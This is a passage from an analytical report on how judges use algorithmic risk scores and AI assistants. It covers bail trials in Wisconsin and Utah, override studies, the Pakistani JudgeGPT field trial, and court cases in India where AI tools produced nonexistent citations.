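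| | Wisconsin, without PSA | Wisconsin, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matches the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Cash bail against a recommendation to release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Release against a stricter recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| All cash bail decisions | 25.2% | 25.6% | 81.7% | 76.4% |

Judges' decisions shifted towards the recommendation by 6.0 points in Utah and 5.6 in Wisconsin, a similar amount even though the two courts differ greatly. Because judges in Utah disagreed with the recommendation far more often without the advice, it removed only about a tenth of the disagreements there, compared with about a fifth in Wisconsin.

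When Utah judges did not have the PSA printout, their decisions matched its recommendations 42.3% of the time, only slightly above the 40% or so expected by chance. They released 20% of the people it would have recommended releasing and 15% of the rest. One possible reason for the weak agreement is that judges had an officer's account of the arrest but no summary of the person's record unless they searched for one. Without that summary, a judge may set bail mostly by the charge.

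The PSA printout also had a different effect in Utah. It raised the release rate from 20% to 28% among people it recommended releasing and hardly changed decisions about the rest, so cash bail became less common overall. Judges who had the printout still imposed cash bail on nearly three quarters of the people it recommended releasing.

### What a needless bail costs

Whether Utah's extra releases were an improvement depends on how harmful one thinks cash bail is. The trial can show only which views of that harm would make the advice worthwhile.

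Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types. "Safe" defendants will not be arrested again whatever the judge decides, and "hopeless" defendants will be arrested again either way. "Preventable" defendants will be arrested again only if released without bail, and "backlash" defendants only if the judge imposes cash bail. Nobody can tell which type a particular person is, since that would require seeing the same person under both decisions.

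In Utah, the advice led to about 53 more releases per thousand cases. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of those people would not be arrested again either way, eight would be arrested only if released without cash bail, and five would be arrested either way. If a new arrest does 1 unit of harm and a cash bail does c units, the advice avoids 53c units of harm from bail and adds eight from arrests. It is therefore worthwhile if c is greater than 8 ÷ 53, or about 0.15. Someone who thinks a cash bail is a fifth as bad as a new arrest should welcome the advice, but someone who thinks it is a tenth as bad should not.

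The method used in Wisconsin gives a different answer because it would count the five hopeless defendants as mistaken releases, along with the eight preventable ones. The advice would be worthwhile only if c were above 13 ÷ 53, or about 0.25. One might also consider bail for a safe person an injustice beyond its ordinary cost. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for each of the 40 safe people lowers the threshold to (8 − 4) ÷ 53, or about 0.08.

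The trial's results partly follow this pattern. The larger the penalty assigned to cash bail, the wider the range of other assumptions under which decisions with the PSA are better. Adding regret about needless bail favours the PSA at first, but the effect weakens as the regret grows. The researchers' formula also increases the penalty for releasing someone whom bail would have kept out of trouble. For many combinations of penalties, the data do not show whether judges did better with or without the PSA.

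This analysis needs a stronger assumption than the comparison of error rates in Wisconsin. To estimate how people would have behaved under the other decision, Imai and colleagues must assume that they have all the information that influenced both the judge's choice and the person's later behaviour. This would be implausible in most courts, because the judge sees the defendant in person, but in Utah the researchers obtained the files the judges used, including the officers' statements.

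The two trials fit Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Frequent overrides do not rule out automation bias, because a judge may reject many recommendations and still accept others without checking them. But because overrides are frequent, it is important to know whether they lead to better decisions.

### The few judges whose overrides help

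A randomised trial produces a single result for a whole court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) instead studied individual judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first places to adopt a pretrial risk score. The judges frequently overrode the tool, both for people it rated low risk and for those it rated high risk.

The researchers compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, because strict judges see less misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) among the people they release even when they predict poorly. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the tool had released the 70% with the lowest scores. Cases went to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use people released by lenient judges to estimate how those jailed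 by stricter ones would have behaved.

On average, judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, which is 15% above the average rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the published version, and add that the judges who beat the tool also made fairer decisions.

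The skilled judges and the others are similar in age, politics and years of experience, and the skilled judges include both strict and lenient ones. The two groups override the risk scores about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded facts. The one notable difference in background is that far fewer of the skilled judges had worked in law enforcement.

The skilled judges differ from the others in how they use information the tool lacks. The researchers showed this by training a second program to imitate judges' release decisions from the recorded facts alone. The imitation keeps a judge's general approach but leaves out whatever the judge learned from the case beyond those facts. The skilled judges made better decisions than their imitation, so what they noticed must have been useful. The other judges did worse than theirs and would have made better decisions by applying their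 own habits mechanically.

Angelova and colleagues traced some of the errors to less skilled judges giving too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors that predict a lot. These judges also set money bail more often, and their results were worse among people released on it. The skilled judges more often ordered treatment for drug use or counselling for mental illness.

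The less skilled judges also reacted strongly to events unrelated to the case at hand. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to jail other people who were low risk on paper. Misconduct did not measurably change as a result.

The researchers also asked the judges which factors mattered when they set money bail. The skilled and less skilled judges gave similar answers about the facts the tool already uses, but differed sharply on everything else. The less skilled judges placed much more importance on demographic characteristics such as race, while the skilled judges placed much more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Survey answers may not match how judges decide, but these agree with the court records.

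The Wisconsin study, in which the judge did better than the PSA on some measures, made a different comparison, so its results don't necessarily contradict these. It compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations under the county's rule, which was stricter than the judge. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness before making their comparison. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still recommend too much cash bail because officials set its threshold too low. The tools and the courts also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

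The main weakness of the study is that it treats preventing misconduct as the judges' only legitimate aim. This is reasonable for bail in that city, where the law requires judges to consider nothing else. The results also held when the researchers changed the definition of misconduct and when they weighted offences by their cost to society. The assumption would be much harder to defend in sentencing.

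### When judges are aiming at something else

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia's introduction of risk scores in sentencing. Judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower scores. The researchers found no measurable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration, although the state had explicitly introduced the scores to reduce its prison population.

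Part of the explanation is that the judges repeatedly gave young defendants lighter sentences than the scores suggested. Young people reoffend more often than older ones, so being young raises a risk score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less blameworthy. A judge who departs from the score for this reason may agree completely with its prediction. Such an override will look like a mistake in any study that measures only reoffending. It also removes much of what the tool could contribute, since age is one of its strongest predictors.

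In a 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac also reported that judges appeared to use risk scores less over time. A trial that covers only the first months after courts adopt a tool might therefore overstate its lasting effect.

Judges may also follow or reject advice because of the blame they would face if a decision went wrong. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a change in Kentucky, where bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others, to separate the effect of a tool's prediction from that of its recommendation. McKay (2025), describing this research in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations changed decisions even where the predictions stayed the same. A recommendation to be lenient raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in cases near the dividing line.

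These judges learned nothing new about the defendant's risk, so better information cannot explain the change. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the judge's liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed official advice can point to that advice, while a judge who went against it, or had none, has to answer for the decision alone.

Elections seem to create a similar pressure in the opposite direction. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. Afterwards their decisions returned to normal, and misconduct rates had hardly changed. A court that only counted overrides would have seen fewer before the election and might have wrongly concluded that its judges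 were using the tool better.

### Race and overrides

Judges sometimes override recommendations more often for one group of defendants than for another. Albright's earlier *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) studied a Kentucky law that made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Among those with moderate scores, judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also became more lenient under the law than judges in counties with larger Black populations. As a result, white defendants benefited more from the tool than Black defendants with comparable scores.

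A difference in override rates does not by itself prove that judges discriminated against individuals. The judges may have known things about the cases that the scores left out and that differed between the groups. But two other findings make it hard to accept this as the whole explanation. The judges who told Angelova and colleagues that race mattered more to them tended to be the ones whose overrides made predictions worse, which would be surprising if race were a proxy for useful knowledge. And the pattern across Kentucky's counties depends on which court a person came before rather than on the facts of the case.

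Racial disparity could remain even if judges had no discretion. In a talk on the Virginia sentencing study, Stevenson (2021) reported racial disparities both in the risk scores and in how judges applied them. In Wisconsin, applying the PSA automatically would have led to more errors than the judge made, particularly for non-white defendants. The judge's departures from the recommendation seem to have protected non-white defendants from needless cash bail. Judges' freedom to override recommendations can widen or narrow racial gaps, depending on how strict the local rule is and which recommendations they reject.

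### Useful knowledge or error

Judges may override so often because they have information the tool lacks, or because they are distracted or biased. The records from Utah offer some support for both explanations.

In cases where judges did not see the PSA but it would have recommended release, 9.8% of the people released had a new arrest within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. The people given cash bail probably spent more time in jail, where the study's definition rules out a new arrest, so the difference in underlying risk may be larger. This suggests that the judges noticed signs of risk in the file that the PSA did not capture. The PSA's recommendations also distinguished levels of risk among the people given cash bail. Of those for whom it would have recommended a stricter decision, 23.1% had a new arrest, compared with 14.0% of those it would have recommended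 releasing.

Imai and colleagues warn that such raw figures cannot show which decisions were right, partly because cash bail may itself make people more or less likely to offend. Someone who loses a job while in jail, for instance, may be more likely to steal afterwards. The judges were also cautious, imposing cash bail on about seven people the PSA would have released for every one who was later arrested again. A judge can be quite good at spotting risk and still impose a lot of needless bail by acting on small differences in risk. Advice about risk will not change such a judge's mind, because the judge disagrees with the tool mainly about how much risk is acceptable.

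For bail, the study by Angelova and colleagues is the strongest evidence on the quality of overrides, because it accounts for differences in strictness between judges. It suggests that most judges' overrides reflect error rather than extra knowledge. The study covers one city and one tool, so its 90% figure should not be applied directly to other courts. Stevenson and Doleac's results show why the figure applies even less to sentencing, where judges may have lawful reasons for leniency that a prediction of reoffending cannot capture.

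Skilled and unskilled judges override the tool about equally often, so a court cannot identify the skilled ones by counting overrides. It would have to compare each judge's results with the tool's at the same release rate, which requires many cases per judge. Requiring every judge to follow the tool would have prevented many mistakes in that city, but it would also have kept the one judge in ten who did better than the tool from overriding it.

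## What happened when Pakistan's judges were given a language model

The trials of risk scores measured how far judges moved towards a recommendation, but a language-model assistant often doesn't make one. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the first large field experiment with such an assistant, which included 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts in Pakistan. All the judges took a course, and most also received JudgeGPT, an assistant the researchers had built for Pakistan's courts.

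The researchers report that districts with a typical share of trained users resolved 6.3% more cases, with no rise in appeals. The trial is good evidence that judges used the tool. The evidence that it helped them resolve more cases is much weaker than the reported margin of error suggests. The trial did not measure whether their decisions became more correct.

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, and about 1.9 million cases were pending in its trial courts in 2024. The average judge in the study decided about 115 cases a month and had little help with research or drafting. Only about a quarter of the judges said before the study that they were familiar with language models.

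### How JudgeGPT answers a question

JudgeGPT looks like an ordinary chatbot and runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. The researchers connected it to a store of 128,292 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes, which they had cut into overlapping passages of several hundred words. When a judge types a question, the program turns it into search terms and ranks the passages by how well their words match. It sends the ten best passages to the model with the question. The model writes an answer with footnotes, which the judge can open to read the source passages. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Hidden instructions also tell the model to cite only cases it has received.

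The design makes invented cases less likely, but a keyword search can still miss the leading case if that judgment uses different words from the judge's question. The model can also misstate a real judgment. A footnote shows that the cited passage exists, but the judge has to read the passage to find out whether it supports the answer.

### What the courses taught

Judges with "targeted" training attended six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, with homework and a final project. They practised using JudgeGPT for legal research, summaries and drafting, and learned to check its citations and claims against the original sources. The lecturers recommended it for improving text and summarising documents. They warned against asking it general legal questions not tied to a particular statute or precedent, because it is especially likely to make things up when answering them.

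The "generic" course also had six lectures but covered technology and law more broadly, including search tools, machine learning and bias. It gave no instruction on JudgeGPT, and only some of the judges who took it received the assistant. It did include some information about the risks of AI, so the trial does not compare judges who had heard of false citations with judges who had not.

### Two rounds of random assignment

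*Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, describes a simpler original plan. Half of about 800 judges would get the assistant and the course at once, and the other half would get them about eight months later. In February 2024 the researchers randomly divided 979 judges in this way. When more judges asked to join, the researchers first combined 205 newcomers with the judges still waiting and randomly assigned them all to new groups, according to a registry update from that spring. They later dropped that scheme and randomized 580 newcomers separately in October. The final groups were as follows.

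| Group | Judges | Date of draw | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 487 | February 2024 | Yes | Targeted, from March 2024 |
| 2 | 492 | February 2024 | Yes | Targeted, from September 2024 |
| 3A | 218 | October 2024 | Yes | Targeted, from February 2025 |
| 3B | 180 | October 2024 | Yes | Generic, from February 2025 |
| 3C | 182 | October 2024 | No | Generic, from February 2025 |

Mehmood and colleagues combine groups 1, 2 and 3A into a single arm of 1,197 judges and compare it with groups 3B and 3C. But the 979 judges who signed up first could not be assigned to 3B or 3C, so most of the comparison is between early and late volunteers, who were not quite alike. In the balance table in the AEA RCT Registry, groups 1 and 2 rated their confidence in legal research at about 6.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.2 in groups 3B and 3C. The early volunteers also used online legal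 resources more. The published paper checks other characteristics, such as age and experience, and finds few differences.

Two comparisons avoid this problem. Groups 1 and 2 came from the same draw, and group 2 had no access until September 2024, but the paper does not report how the two groups differed in the meantime. Groups 3A, 3B and 3C also came from one draw, and the paper reports some results for them separately.

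### Use of the assistant, with and without targeted training

Over the whole study period, judges with targeted training sent about 212 prompts each (margin of error 26), and judges with the generic course sent about 25 (margin of error 18). Groups 1 and 2 had longer to use the tool, which exaggerates the difference, but a large gap remains when the researchers count from the week each judge got access. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts on average, and the others fewer than 50. Some of the early prompts were homework, since the targeted course set assignments that required AI, but homework cannot explain the whole gap because it kept widening after the course ended.

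The number of people who logged in during a month peaked at 692 in March 2025 and had fallen to 234, about 15% of all accounts, by May 2026.

In a follow-up survey, 55% of judges in the control group (3C), which had no access to JudgeGPT, said they used some AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore mostly compares JudgeGPT with whatever tools judges had found for themselves. Frequent AI use was 13 percentage points higher in the three groups with targeted training combined than in the control group, though the results for those three groups differ a good deal.

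| Compared with group 3C | Change in share of frequent AI users | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, targeted training | +21 points | ±10 |
| Group 2, targeted training | +7 points | ±12 |
| Group 3A, targeted training | +8 points | ±13 |
| Group 3B, generic training | +7 points | ±15 |

Comparing groups 3A and 3B is the fairest test of the training, and their results on this question are almost identical. The apparent advantage of targeted training comes mainly from group 1, the first judges to receive the tool. The margins of error are wide enough that there could still be a real difference between 3A and 3B, and 71 judges in group 3A never received an account because they did not fill in a required survey. Logins and prompts would be a better test than judges' own descriptions of their habits, but Mehmood and colleagues do not report them separately for group 3A.

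Judges' support for using AI assistants in court rose by about 0.22 points, from an average of 3.5 on a four-point scale, whichever course they took. The judges with generic training approved of the tool as much as the others but used it far less, another case where attitude and behaviour did not match.

The gap in prompts is so large that targeted training probably led judges to use JudgeGPT more. The comparison does not establish that training made judges decide better or faster. The court records on resolved cases end in December 2024, before any judge who took the generic course had access to JudgeGPT, so they cannot be used to separate the effect of the training from the effect of the tool.

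### What judges asked it to do

The researchers had a language model sort the judges' conversations by task. For the average judge, about 40% were open legal questions, the kind the targeted course warned against. Requests to improve existing text made up another 17%, requests for new text 15%, requests for statutes or precedents 12%, and requests for summaries only 4%.

About 8% asked what the decision in a particular case should be. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a business their late father may have owned, and asked "what should be the fate of case?" The researchers' broader category of requests that leave a substantial part of the judging to the assistant, such as writing a judgment from the bare facts, made up 18% of the average judge's conversations. The paper concludes that judges do not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is a fair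 description of most conversations, but 18% is a considerable share for work of this kind.

Compared with judges who took the generic course, judges with targeted training used the assistant for a larger share of text improvement and summarising, and a smaller share of open legal questions. They also more often decided the substance first and then told the assistant what to write. This fits what the lecturers taught and is the trial's best evidence that training can change how judges rely on a tool, as well as how often they use it. However, the comparison still includes the early volunteers, whose habits may have differed before the training.

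### Did the courts resolve more cases?

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district and year, but not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore measured each district's exposure as the number of its judges in group 1 divided by all its judges. They then estimated, in simplified form:

cases resolved = district's usual level + national change that year + β × exposure (in 2024 only) + effect of staffing

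The estimate of β was 9,239, so a district where a fifth of the judges were in group 1 would resolve about 1,848 more cases a year (0.2 × 9,239). That is 6.3% of the average district's 29,200. The reported margin of error is only about 235 cases, which would put the increase between 5.5% and 7.1%.

The implied gain per judge is hard to believe. An average district has about 20 judges, so the estimate works out to 462 extra cases a year (9,239 ÷ 20) for each judge in group 1, a third more than such a judge would normally decide. Judges with targeted training sent only a little over 200 prompts in their first 40 weeks, or about five a week, so each prompt would have led to about two extra resolved cases. A judge might reuse one draft order in many similar cases, and some probably used other AI tools after the course. The judges in group 2 also had JudgeGPT from September and may account for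 part of the gain. Even so, the gain would be remarkably large for so few prompts.

The exposure figures are also inconsistent. Exposure is a share of judges, so it cannot exceed 1, but the paper's summary statistics list values up to 48. They also give a standard deviation of 4.9, while the text gives 0.20. If the calculation used the values in the table, a few extreme districts may have largely determined the result. The estimate would imply about 443,000 extra cases in a district with a value of 48, while the highest annual total for any district was about 683,000.

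The number of cases closed nationally also rose sharply, from 1.8 million in 2022 to 3.3 million in 2023 and nearly 5.0 million in 2024. The formula subtracts the same national change from every district, although a 50% rise adds far more cases in a large district than in a small one. If larger districts had higher exposure, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT would include some of their ordinary growth. The researchers found no significant link between exposure and a district's size or earlier caseload, which makes this less likely.

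Exposure was also only partly random. Chance determined which volunteers received the tool first, but the share of a district's judges who had it also depended on how many had volunteered. Districts with many volunteers may have been speeding up anyway. The researchers could have reduced the problem by comparing districts with similar numbers of volunteers, but they adjusted only for the number of sitting judges and vacant posts.

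In the researchers' own checks, the estimate stayed positive when they left out each region in turn, and it was far larger than the estimates they got by reshuffling the assignments at random. When they used the logarithm of the number of treated judges instead of the share, the estimate was still positive, but with all their adjustments the margin of error just included zero. The tool may well have increased the number of resolved cases, but the size of the increase is much less certain than the published margin of error suggests.

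The trial's registered plan also listed resolved cases as only a secondary outcome, to be studied if the data became available. The main outcomes were course attendance, use of the tool, the quality of judgments, and judges' opinions of AI. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge departing from the plan and explain that the records of resolved cases were not available when they registered the trial.

### Appeals and the quality of judgments

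Faster decisions could be careless, so the researchers looked at appeals. There were about 19 appeals for every 1,000 resolved cases. At 20% exposure, the estimated change was a fall of 0.17, with a margin of error of 0.19. This is somewhat reassuring, though it depends on the same exposure figures. The records cover only appeals heard within the district courts, and it may take years to learn how often higher courts reverse these decisions.

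To measure quality more directly, the researchers used judgments that participating judges submitted during the course. The registered plan had called for a random sample of each judge's work from the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges. Submitted judgments are weaker evidence of quality because judges may have sent their better ones.

GPT-5-mini, a language model, compared judgments that the same judge had written before and after the course. It assessed their clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning without being told which came first. It chose the later judgment in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. This difference of 17 points has a margin of error of 17 points. A further test, which allowed for the small number of judges, found no clear sign that the assistant had any effect with either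 course (p = 0.19).

Two Pakistani lawyers checked the scoring on 90 pairs of judgments. Leaving out ties, they agreed with each other on the better judgment 73% of the time and with the model 71% of the time, so the model seems to agree with a lawyer about as often as another lawyer does. But the lawyers and the model had only the judgments to go on, so a clear and well-organised judgment could score highly even if the judge had misread the evidence. A model may also give higher scores to prose written by a similar model, and judges with JudgeGPT submitted more text that a detection program classified as AI-generated.

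The length and readability of judgments did not measurably change, and the researchers did not find more bias in how judgments discussed women or religion. The effect on references to statutes and precedents is less clear. Judges with the assistant made about three fewer references than the control group's average of seven, whichever course they took. Neither group's drop was statistically significant on its own, but the test for any effect across the two groups was (p = 0.04). The judges could have been writing more concisely or researching less thoroughly.

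The paper's appendix includes a warning that access without proper training may reduce the quality of judgments. The published results do not support this. The estimate for judges given the generic course is positive, but its margin of error is too wide to conclude much from it.

### The savings estimate

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves the courts $38.50. This figure is the value of the judges' time that the tool would free if the estimated gain is real. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* presented it as a return on investment, but no court cut its budget or staff.

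The calculation starts with ten judges who each resolve 115 cases a month, or 1,150 in total. With JudgeGPT, each judge is assumed to resolve 153.5, so eight judges could do the same work. Employing two fewer judges, at $12,323 a year each, would save $24,646 a year. JudgeGPT costs $6.50 a month for each active user, or $624 a year for eight judges. The net saving is $24,022 a year, about 38.5 times the cost of JudgeGPT.

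The calculation's main assumption is the increase of 38.5 cases per judge per month, which comes from the doubtful estimate for districts. It also assumes that all eight judges keep using the tool every month. It includes the costs of computing and storage but not of building the tool, running the courses or helping users. When the researchers roughly tripled the monthly cost to $20 to allow for these, the saving fell to $11.80 per dollar.

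The tool is so cheap compared with a salary that even a small gain could pay for it. If the true gain were a tenth of the estimate, and courts could save fractions of a post, the same method would still give a saving of about $4 for each dollar spent at the original cost. The financial case therefore depends on whether there is any lasting gain.

### Correctness, checking and other courts

Nobody determined the right answer in any of the trial's cases, so the trial cannot show whether individual outcomes became more correct. A court could resolve more cases, write better judgments and see few appeals, yet still decide more cases wrongly. To test this, experts would need to read the case files as well as the judgments for at least a random sample of cases.

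The trial also cannot show whether judges caught JudgeGPT's mistakes. The researchers classified what judges typed but not JudgeGPT's replies, and they do not report how often judges opened the footnotes. They counted the citations in the submitted judgments but did not report whether they were genuine. Looking up every citation would be a simple first step, since courts elsewhere have issued rulings that cite nonexistent cases.

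The effects could be quite different in better-staffed courts. According to the paper, the European Union has about 22 judges per 100,000 people, and England and Wales have 30. A judge with a clerk and fewer cases may gain little from help with grammar and summaries, but would have more time to check the output. Within Pakistan, the results apply only to judges who volunteered, about half of the country's trial judges.

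The models have also changed. Systems much stronger than GPT-4 may answer open legal questions well enough that the course's warning against asking such questions becomes too strict. But if errors become rarer and more plausible, judges may check less and miss more of the errors that remain. The trial cannot show which effect would be larger. It is also unlikely to show long-term effects on judges' own skills, because the 182 judges in the control group seem to have received JudgeGPT in June 2025, when the number of accounts rose by 183.

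## How overreliance arises in court

The Pakistani trial recorded what judges asked their assistant, but not whether they caught its mistakes. Court records from India and the United States show several cases in which a judge issued a ruling that contained invented material and later had to account for it. This is overreliance, or following a tool when it is wrong. Overreliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other available information. But a judge can also follow a wrong output without knowing a machine produced it.

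### Four precedents that did not exist

In August 2025 a trial judge in Vijayawada, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, ruled on a procedural point in a land dispute. The court had sent a lawyer, called an advocate commissioner, to find out whether the disputed plot lay within land that one of the defendants had bought. The defendants asked the judge to strike out the commissioner's report, alleging that the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and had not brought a surveyor. The judge refused because the report was only one piece of evidence and the parties could challenge it at trial. To support her ruling, she cited four earlier judgments that did not exist.

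The defendants challenged her order, and the High Court asked her to explain the citations. Tilhari recounts her explanation in the High Court's January 2026 decision, *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*. She said she had used an AI tool for the first time and believed the four references it displayed were genuine and relevant. She looked for them in law journals and official databases only after the High Court's request, and found none of them.

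One of the four citations in the higher courts' orders has the year 1071. That may be a typo for 1971, but anyone who had tried to look up the case would have noticed it. The other three look ordinary, with party names, a plausible year, and a volume and page number.

The High Court upheld the order anyway. Tilhari reasoned that an invented citation is not enough to overturn a decision if the judge applied the right legal principles correctly. He then cited real Supreme Court judgments, under which a commissioner's report helps a court but does not bind it. On this view, the tool gave the judge false reasons for a correct result, so a study that measured only outcomes would count the case as a success.

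The Supreme Court of India took a harsher view in February, in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026). It declared that basing a decision on invented judgments is misconduct and not merely an error, and it barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report for the time being. The order was preliminary. The court wanted to examine the consequences in more detail, and it notified the government's senior law officers and the Bar Council of India. It said it was concerned with the process of adjudication, not the result. A losing party cannot properly challenge a judge's reasons if the authorities behind them do not exist.

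### Why checking loses out to reading

A judge needs only a few seconds to read a paragraph that cites a case. Suppose it takes two minutes to check whether the case exists, and 20 minutes to check whether it supports the paragraph. For a ruling with 12 citations, the first check would take 24 minutes and the second would take four hours. The average judge in the Pakistani trial decided about 115 cases a month, or roughly five per working day, and could not spend four hours checking the citations in each.

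A simple model describes the choice. Let p be the judge's estimate of the chance that a passage is wrong, L the harm if it is, and c the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile to the judge when

p × L > c.

A fluent passage with neatly formatted citations lowers p, the perceived chance of an error, even if the real chance is unchanged. Relying on these signs used to be fairly safe, because a lawyer who supplied the volume and page number of a judgment had usually seen it or copied the reference from someone who had. But a language model can produce a citation in the same format for a judgment that doesn't exist.

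Even a low error rate matters when a ruling has many citations. If each citation has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error among 12 is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. If exactly one is wrong, a judge who checks three of the 12 at random has a 75% chance of missing it.

Invented contents attributed to real cases are harder to detect than invented cases, because a search for the name shows that the case exists and only someone who reads it will find the error. The Delhi High Court had to consider this problem in *SNV Aviation Pvt Ltd versus ABS Tour and Travels* (2026). A tour operator had sued the airline Akasa Air over a cancelled booking of 640 tickets and won 10.88 million rupees. The airline appealed and alleged that the trial judge had drafted the judgment with AI. It gave the court a table of real Supreme Court decisions and the propositions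 that the trial judge had wrongly attributed to them.

The High Court said that the judgment's style gave a first impression of AI use, but that it could not yet be certain. People also misread cases without software. The dispute therefore illustrates an error that takes a lot of work to detect, but it does not show that AI caused the error.

### A first number or a first draft

In the Delhi case, the trial court also treated revenue as profit. It awarded the tour operator 10.88 million rupees for lost profits, a figure taken directly from the operator's claim. This was the full price of 640 tickets at 17,000 rupees each, and the High Court said the trial court obviously could not award all of it as profit.

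The trial judge may simply have accepted the claim. But people also tend to move their estimates towards a number they have already seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave short hypothetical cases to 167 American federal magistrate judges. In one, a truck with faulty brakes had severely injured the plaintiff, and the judges had to say how much they would award. Some first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. The request was hopeless, given the injuries. Judges who had not seen it awarded $1,249,000 on average, and judges who had seen it awarded $882,000, or 29% less.

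The strength of the effect can be expressed as a weight, w, that the average judge gives to the irrelevant number:

award with anchor = (1 − w) × award without anchor + w × anchor

With these figures, w = (1,249 − 882) ÷ (1,249 − 75), or about 0.31. The judges decided as if the $75,000 threshold deserved almost a third of the weight, although it contained no information about the injury.

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found a similar effect in Germany in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006). Legal professionals read a shoplifting case and rolled dice to set the prosecutor's sentencing demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give either three or nine months. The average sentence was about 5.3 months after the lower demand and 7.8 months after the higher one. Each extra month in the demand therefore added about 0.4 months to the sentence, even though the participants had rolled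 the dice themselves.

Evidence from real courts also suggests that recommendations anchor judges' decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in which people had miscalculated the sentence recommended by official guidelines, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list the study among those consistent with anchoring. A miscalculated guideline closely resembles a faulty risk score, because the judge receives an official recommendation that is wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors in bail decisions but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

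Unlike a roll of the dice, an AI tool's recommendation usually contains some information, so a judge who moves towards it may be right to do so. The judge overrelies on the tool when they move further than its accuracy justifies. In experiments where lay people predicted reoffending, advice had only a modest effect. Participants in a 2019 study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed their predictions in 7% of cases after they saw an algorithm's advice. In another 2019 study, by Green and Chen, participants with advice predicted better than those without it but still did much worse than the algorithm. Overall, participants in these experiments gave the advice too little weight. However, they were not judges, and they received a risk assessment, not a text that they could adopt as their own.

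The experiments on anchoring did not test drafts either, so their results apply to drafts only by analogy. A draft would probably influence a judge more than a number does. A judge can reject a suggested figure and keep everything else, but a draft also determines which issue comes first, which facts appear in the chronology and which authorities the judge sees. In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, calls such choices "micro-judgments" and argues that judges have done much of the deciding by the time they rule. Current AI tools make these choices in seconds and present only the polished answer, which she considers far more dangerous than invented citations. Her argument rests on experience and older research on bias, not on measurements of AI drafts.

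### What a summary leaves out

In the contract dispute between a manufacturer and a supplier, suppose an AI assistant summarizes 3,000 pages in 60 statements, each with a page reference. The judge looks up all 60, and every one is correct. The file also contains an email in which the manufacturer agreed to accept late deliveries for the rest of the year, but the summary omits it. The judge has checked the summary as carefully as anyone could expect and still missed the fact that may decide the case.

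A judge can use a summary's references to check its statements, but has to read the rest of the file to find what it omits. The summary also affects what the judge looks for there. If it presents the dispute as a plain case of late delivery, the judge will probably turn to the clauses on delivery dates and damages, and nothing in the summary will prompt a search for emails in which the manufacturer gave up its rights. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which jurors and professional judges showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing view. A judge with this bias could read much of the original file and become more confident in an incomplete account.

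The parties provide some protection, because the supplier's lawyer has a strong incentive to find the email and show it to the judge. This works less well when one side has no lawyer, and it doesn't work at all in a procedure like Utah's, where the judge sets bail from a paper file and neither side speaks. It could also fail when both sides have lawyers, if they search the documents with similar tools and overlook the same page.

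An omission is also hard to discover later, because a missing email leaves nothing in the judgment for readers to check, whereas they can try to look up an invented case. Most failures that have become public are false citations and quotations, which probably reflects what readers can detect as much as what goes wrong.

### Work the judge never saw

Two American federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out errors. In both cases, someone in chambers other than the judge had used an AI tool.

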